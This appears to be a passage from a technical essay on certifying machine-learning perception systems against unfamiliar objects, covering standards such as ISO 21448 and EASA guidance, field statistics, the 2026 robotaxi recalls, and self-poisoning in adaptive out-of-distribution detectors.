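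Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, allow the network to make mistakes with some probability. They divide the car's possible speeds and distances from an obstacle into cells, and use labelled data to calculate a range for the chance of detecting the obstacle in each cell. The range accounts for limited data and for differences within the cell. They combine these ranges with a model of the car and its controller to calculate the lowest probability of staying safe that is consistent with them. They prove that, with high probability, this result doesn't overstate the safety of the real system. In tests on automatic braking, including one with a modern object detector in a driving simulator, their estimates were cautious, while those from simpler methods sometimes weren't.

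None of these proofs establishes whether the assumed bound holds for novel categories. If the tug's camera reports a clear path when an unlisted obstacle is in view, the distance error can exceed 1 metre, and the proof doesn't apply.

A probabilistic bound can hold on average and still lead to a wrong estimate of the whole system's risk. Suppose the tug has three camera frames to detect an obstacle, and data show that it misses at most 20% of obstacles in any frame. If misses in different frames are independent, the chance of missing an obstacle in all three is at most 0.8%. Now suppose that it misses listed obstacles 19% of the time in each frame, but that 1% of obstacles are of an unlisted kind that it never detects. The average miss rate per frame is 19.8%, so the bound holds. But the chance of missing an obstacle in all three frames is about 1.7%, roughly twice the calculated limit, because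 extra frames don't help the network detect the unlisted kind.

A developer can correct this by giving each category its own bound, but only for categories with labelled examples. For the rest, the bound has to come from held-back categories, so it carries the uncertainty of that test. If the network stays within the bound on 30 randomly chosen held-back categories, it could still violate it on up to about 9.5% of novel ones. The safety case should state this figure next to the proof.

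### What the rules ask about unfamiliar inputs

ISO 21448 is the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function isn't good enough for the situation. It divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*). Developers must look for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, check the known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones through further testing. They must then show that the residual risk is acceptable.

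In this standard, "unknown" means unknown to the developers, not missing from the classifier's list of categories. Developers may know that a penny-farthing could appear on the road and still leave it off the list. Such cases are easier because the developers can test the car with a real penny-farthing. To find scenarios that nobody has thought of, Hodge and colleagues have one language model propose them and a second criticize them, then run the results in a simulator. This can widen the search, though it doesn't show how many scenarios remain undiscovered.

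Patel and Jung (2026) write in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and doesn't state what holds in another. They tested how much this matters for networks that find cars in laser scans. They chose a threshold to limit the share of wrong detections under one condition, then used it unchanged under others. When they treated each scan as an independent sample, the share of wrong detections exceeded the limit after some of the moves to longer distances, to rain and to a different detector. In rain, the AUROC didn't fall, so an assessor who looked only at that figure would have missed the problem.

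However, scans from the same drive aren't independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither of their datasets was large enough to show that any limit was met. Their test therefore has three possible results: the limit is met, it isn't, or the data are inconclusive. A safety case would benefit from allowing an inconclusive result too, since developers may be tempted to report a lack of evidence of failure as a pass.

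ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. Its scope includes unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, according to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*. Patel and Jung explain that if an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some of the possible inputs, its developers must identify this and report it to the people designing the larger system. A classifier with a fixed list of categories seems a clear example. Its developers would tell the vehicle's designers that they need a fallback for objects outside that list.

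In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still turning its guidance into rules. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, states that performance on new data can be guaranteed only if the inputs fit the distribution expected during development. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* asks developers to provide an indication of confidence with the system's outputs and to monitor whether the system remains within its operating domain. A confidence figure alone is weak protection against novel categories, because a network trained without beetles can label one a mayfly with 94% confidence.

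The German Aerospace Center has flight-tested a runtime monitor for a camera system that looks for people on the ground as an air taxi comes in to land. The monitor, described in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025), combines several smaller monitors that each watch a different aspect of the operating conditions. It also detects out-of-distribution inputs. Torens and colleagues conclude from the flight tests that such monitoring can support both performance and safety.

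That is useful evidence that the approach works outside a simulator, but it doesn't establish a miss rate for unlisted objects. Height, speed and light can be within limits while an unfamiliar object is on the landing site, and a monitor that measures only such conditions can't detect it. Protection therefore depends on the out-of-distribution check, which needs its own test on held-back categories.

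In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking whether a developer's evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how the operator will detect unexpected behaviour after release. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, which the Uber crash illustrates.

EASA published its formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. It had not appeared by 10 September, when Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) described the programme. The industry is writing its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents are due in June 2027.

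| Text | Latest status | Relevance to unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | In use | Developers must search for unknown hazardous scenarios and show that the residual risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | In use | Developers must report it if an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some inputs |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Non-binding guidance since March 2024 | Systems should indicate confidence and monitor their operating domain |
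| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Extends the guidance to systems with little or no human supervision |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses pending on 10 September | General requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics |
| EASA's second proposal | Still to come on 10 September 2026 | Would adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation |
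| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft; target publication date 31 December 2026 | Development and assurance of aviation systems that use machine learning |

None of these texts specifies a maximum miss rate for novel categories, a novelty score, or how many categories a developer must hold back. Hodge and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 specifies what developers must achieve but not how to achieve or verify it. Werner (2026) likewise points out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA doesn't specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives. This flexibility is reasonable, since a miss rate that is tolerable for a yard tug could be disastrous for an air taxi. But it means the developer has to propose the numbers, and the assessor has to decide both whether they are strict enough and whether the evidence supports them.

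## Risks that remain after certification

Suppose the yard tug has its laser scanner, the scanner and camera fail independently, and an assessor has accepted the calculated rate of one collision in about 67,000 hours. The factory runs twenty such tugs for 4,000 hours a year each, or 80,000 hours in total, so the assessor has accepted an average of 1.2 collisions a year. There is a 70% chance of at least one collision in the first year, and a single collision wouldn't show that anybody had made a mistake. Four or more would be a reason to reopen the case, because that many would happen in only about 3% of years if the estimate were correct.

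Somebody estimated that risk and accepted it. Other risks lie outside the assumptions, and no stated probability covers them. For example, a supplier might start leaving sheets of clear plastic in the yard, which neither sensor detects. The safety case assumed that future obstacles would resemble the held-back ones, and its figure of 67,000 hours holds only if they do. The developer could try to include the possibility of such a change in the calculation. With a 10% chance that it happens, and one collision per 1,000 hours if it does, the overall rate would be about one in 8,800 hours. But nearly all of that rate depends on the 10%, which is invented, and nobody has data for a better figure. A safety case should therefore give the rate that applies if its assumptions hold, and separately list each assumption with a sign that would show it had failed.

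### How each failure shows in service

| What goes wrong | Does the estimate include it? | What people might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of novel categories changes | No | Sometimes fewer alarms |
| Novel objects become more frequent | Up to the assumed limit on π | More alarms |
| A novel object closely resembles a known one | Only if the test included equally close cases | An implausible count for the known category |
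| The object never reaches the classifier | Only if the test covered the whole system | Fewer images than objects |
| People stop heeding alarms | Only if somebody measured their response | Quick dismissals |
| Somebody looks for the gaps | No | Possibly nothing |

The field-sample guarantee doesn't cover changes in the mix of novel species, and such a change can look like an improvement because the taxonomist has fewer alarms to check. In the earlier example, the detection rate fell from 95.1% to 79.5% when a hard-to-detect mayfly became as common as an easily detected beetle. With 500 novel specimens, genuine alarms fall from about 475 to about 398, and the survey is worse because misses rise from about 25 to about 102.

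An increase in how often novel objects appear is easier to notice because genuine alarms increase too. If π doubles from 5% to 10% and the mix stays the same, misses double from 25 to 50 and genuine alarms double from 475 to 950.

If an unlisted species looks just like a listed mayfly, any sign of it will be in the results. For example, a cold-water mayfly might seem to be thriving in a warm lake. Someone who knows the animals has to check the results for such signs.

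A novelty detector can only score the images it receives. In many systems, an earlier program finds the objects in a scene and cuts out a picture of each. If that program learned only from listed categories, it may treat an unlisted object as background, so the detector never scores it or raises an alarm. If the program finds 90% of unlisted objects and the detector catches 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%. A test on ready-cut photographs would still give 95%. In an insect survey, a technician can check for missed objects by counting. If 2,000 insects go through the machine and it stores 1,940 images, 60 insects have no image.

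People may stop heeding alarms because most are false. At a precision of 14%, a scientist must dismiss six false alarms for every genuine one and may start dismissing alarms at a glance. If the scientist wrongly dismisses one genuine alarm in five, the detection rate falls from 95% to 76%. The laboratory can measure how often this happens by including, without the scientist's knowledge, specimens that another expert has already identified.

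An importer who wants to get a pest past the system can try different species until the detector handles one badly. A detector that passes a test on 30 held-back species without a failure might still fail on up to 9.5% of novel species. At that rate, an importer who tries 30 novel species at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that the detector handles badly, and can then send only that species.

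### What event-free hours can show

Time in service also provides evidence. If dangerous events happen independently at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of none in N hours is exp(−rN). As with the held-back species, the 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

r = −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

To show that a system has fewer than one event in ten million hours, its developer needs about 30 million event-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running 12 hours a day would take nearly seven years to accumulate them. If the developer decides in advance to allow one event, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours.

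The rule holds only if somebody notices every event. If experts discover only one in ten of the survey's misses, N specimens without a reported miss support a limit of 30/N. The rate must also stay constant, so thirty million hours without clear plastic in the yard provide no evidence about clear plastic.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, assessed ten ways to reduce this burden for driver assistance and automated driving. They found that all ten had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace tests on real roads.

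One of the more promising approaches is to estimate separately how often the tug meets an unlisted obstacle and how often such an encounter ends in a collision. Showing directly that the tug has at most one such collision in 50,000 hours would take 150,000 hours without one. But if the developer can establish from the yard log that the tug meets at most one unlisted obstacle per 100 hours, it only has to show that at most one encounter in 500 ends in a collision. About 1,840 staged encounters without a collision would be enough, with 97.5% confidence in each of the two estimates so that their error probabilities add up to 5%. However, this evidence has the same weakness as a held-back test, because the developer has to choose the obstacles for the staged encounters.

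Some of the other savings come from demanding less evidence. The example in ISO 21448 uses 67% confidence, and raising that to 99% roughly quadruples the required distance. Betschinske and colleagues call lowering the confidence without a good justification a major threat to validity.

Bayesian methods combine the test results with a *prior*, a starting belief about the rate. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, a test with zero events gives the same limit of 3/N. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative, puts more weight on rates near zero and gives about 1.9/N. This reduces the testing needed from thirty million hours to about nineteen million without any new evidence. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the even prior until there is an accepted way to justify another.

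Sequential tests let the developer check results along the way and stop as soon as they are clear. In an ordinary test, a developer who keeps driving after a failure gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. But a standard sequential test doesn't usefully lower the minimum distance. To do so at 99% confidence, it would need a more than 92% chance of failing a system that meets its target.

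A developer could also test mostly on difficult routes and then weight the results to match ordinary driving. Betschinske and colleagues found no one who had worked out how to do this for road tests.

### The robotaxi recalls of 2026

Driverless taxis in the United States now drive enough for rare failures to appear. A recall of these cars usually means a software update sent over the air.

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (2026). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) counted at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software. On 18 June, Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over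 Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) reported that Waymo had updated the software, but ABC7 reported the same day that federal filings described a fix as "under development".

On 20 June, an autonomous taxi from Amazon's Zoox drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene that had no cones around it. It braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped and backed out with remote guidance from an employee. The software "may fail to detect heavy smoke", according to the recall report quoted in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* (Barmann, 2026). In July, Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 cars and updated their software (*Amazon’s Zoox Recalls Entire Robotaxi Fleet to Fix Smoke Detection Flaw*, Ubergizmo, 2026).

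Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was again about closed freeway lanes, which Waymo cars had entered in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but on 9 November three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, and on 30 November it was still working on a remedy.

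The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection. A car had obeyed a police officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the update for that recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The recalls mostly involved unfamiliar situations rather than unlisted categories. Cones, signs and police officers are ordinary road objects, and a car could recognize all of them and still misjudge what they mean together. Smoke comes closest to a novel category, but it is unclear from the quoted report whether the software lacked a category for smoke or had one and failed to recognize the smoke. The recalls therefore provide no miss rate for novel objects. They also don't show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and Rivers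 cites Waymo's own figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

The incidents show that hazards can remain despite everything a developer does before release, and that the first fix may not work. Before the 6 November update, there was about one incident every 4.6 days. Even if the update had fixed the problem completely, it would have taken about 14 days of the same freeway driving without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. The three cars on 9 November apparently entered the same construction zone, so their incidents probably count as one failure rather than three. If one car mishandles a closure, others running the same software are likely to mishandle it too.

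Waymo had a similar problem with stopped school buses. It released a fix in late 2025, but Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened afterward. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed.

### Watching for change without labels

An operator would like to notice a change before it causes harm, and ISO 21448 requires monitoring in the field. The cheapest signal is the share of images that raise an alarm:

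alarm share = π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false alarm rate

A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags 5.75% of specimens when 1% belong to categories absent from training, and 7.25% when 3% do. In a survey of 10,000 specimens, alarms rise from 575 to 725, which is obvious because chance typically changes the count by about 23. In a survey of 500, they rise from 29 to 36, which is easy to mistake for chance.

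The survey could also produce 725 alarms if π is still 1% but stronger ethanol has raised the false alarm rate to 6.5%. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proves that no method can always distinguish these two explanations without labels.

Suppose a new species produces exactly the same scores as the strangest-looking 10% of listed insects, and makes up 5% of the specimens in one lake. In total, 14.5% of the specimens there look this strange (5% newcomers and 9.5% listed insects). A second lake could produce identical scores with listed insects alone, if a few more of them looked strange. A method that limits false alarms to 10% can flag at most 10% of the specimens in the second lake. Since it can't tell the lakes apart, it flags at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the newcomers in the first. In general, the highest detection rate that any such method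 can guarantee is:

α/[π + α(1 − π)]

where α is the permitted false alarm rate.

Balachandran also shows how to reset a threshold without labels after conditions change. If at most 20% of the specimens are novel and the target false alarm rate, α, is 10%, the system flags only the 8% with the highest scores. Listed insects make up at least 80% of the specimens, so even if every flagged specimen were listed, the false alarm rate would be at most 8/80, or 10%. In the experiments, detectors calibrated on training images with the same target had an average false alarm rate of 19.4%. The new method kept the rate below 10% in all 1,695 cases where changed conditions had clearly raised it. The median detection rate was 67% of what a threshold set with labels would have achieved.

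This method makes monitoring harder because the number of alarms no longer rises when more specimens are novel. If 30% of specimens were novel, the system would flag at most 7% of all specimens and miss at least three quarters of the novel ones. A survey that uses this method should also keep counting how many specimens pass the original threshold.

### Labelling alarms and adding categories

Somebody has to identify some of the specimens to find out why alarms have increased. An expert who checks every alarm learns how many are genuine and which unlisted species keep appearing, but learns nothing about specimens of unlisted species that raised no alarm.

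A random audit of the specimens that raised no alarm would reveal some misses, but it is a weak test when novel specimens are rare. In the example with 100 novel specimens among 10,000, the system names 9,425 specimens, 20 of them novel. If an expert checks 299 of the named specimens and finds no novel ones, the 95% upper limit on their share is 1%. That limit corresponds to about 94 specimens, almost as many as the 100 novel ones in the whole survey, so even a nearly useless detector could pass this audit. It is more efficient to check many specimens that scored just below the threshold, plus a smaller random sample of the rest to search for close look-alikes. The laboratory must then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

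Suppose 60 specimens of an unlisted beetle have raised alarms and the laboratory decides to add the beetle to the list. Those 60 all looked odd. Others may have looked enough like a listed species to get its name, and their photographs would still be in the archive under that name. The laboratory should search for them before retraining. Otherwise the new classifier will learn the beetle from an unrepresentative sample, and may also train on photographs of it labelled as another species.

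After retraining, the laboratory needs a new threshold, certified bounds, held-back test and estimate of π. If the beetle was one of the 30 held-back species, only 29 remain. The event-free hours were also accumulated by the old version. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly, so evidence from one version may not apply to the next.

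An easy first check is to run both versions on the same archived photographs and have an expert examine every specimen whose name or alarm has changed. This can reveal whether an update makes the system worse on species in the archive, but not on species nobody has photographed. Since each update requires so much new evidence, the survey might do better to add new categories once a year than whenever one appears.

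### Detectors that learn from their own alarms

Some detectors update themselves in service without labels. One type stores images it has classified as novel and gives higher novelty scores to new images that resemble them. It adds a fixed share of each batch to the store, such as the 10% with the highest scores. If a batch contains only listed insects, every image it adds is a mistake. Listed insects that resemble those images then get higher scores, so more of them enter the store. Balachandran calls this *self-poisoning*.

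Let ρ be the share of the store that consists of mistakes. Balachandran measured how the share of mistakes among new additions, q, depends on ρ in 96 combinations of networks and data, covering images, text and documents. The relation was very close to a straight line:

q(ρ) = a + bρ

Here a is the share of mistakes among additions to a clean store, and b measures how strongly existing mistakes lead to new ones. The store settles where additions contain the same share of mistakes as the store itself:

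ρ = a/(1 − b)

If b is 1 or more, the store eventually consists almost entirely of mistakes, however small a is. The paper's results show that a value of b below 1 isn't enough to make the mistakes benign, despite the claim in its abstract. With b = 0.95, the store settles at 20% mistakes if a is 1%, and at 100% if a is 5%. In the experiments, where b was between 0.93 and 0.96 and a was about 5%, mistakes ended up making up more than 90% of the store.

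Updating harmed detection most when novel images were rare and arrived in bursts, as unlisted insects from the same net might. With bursts and a novelty rate of 10% or less, the updated detector's AUROC was on average 16 percentage points lower than the same detector's without updates, and 11 points lower in a repeat of the experiment. At a novelty rate of 1%, updating made detection worse in all 96 combinations. Detectors that stored images they classified as *known* lost only about 3 points.

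Balachandran's remedy compares each candidate with a fixed reserve of known images, collected before the system enters service. An image can enter the store only if it scores higher than roughly 99.4% of the reserve. The contents of the store don't affect what enters it, so mistakes already there can't cause more. Mistakes made up at most about 11% of the store in the main experiments. The limit on wrong additions holds even if an attacker chooses the novel images, as long as the known images remain exchangeable with the reserve, a condition that stronger ethanol could break.

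The remedy stops the poisoning but doesn't improve detection, because it ranks images exactly as the detector without updates does. At the same permitted false alarm rate, the version with a protected store had a median detection rate 11 percentage points lower than a version that ignored the store. The insect survey would probably do better to leave its detector unchanged between releases and retrain it only on specimens that a taxonomist has identified.
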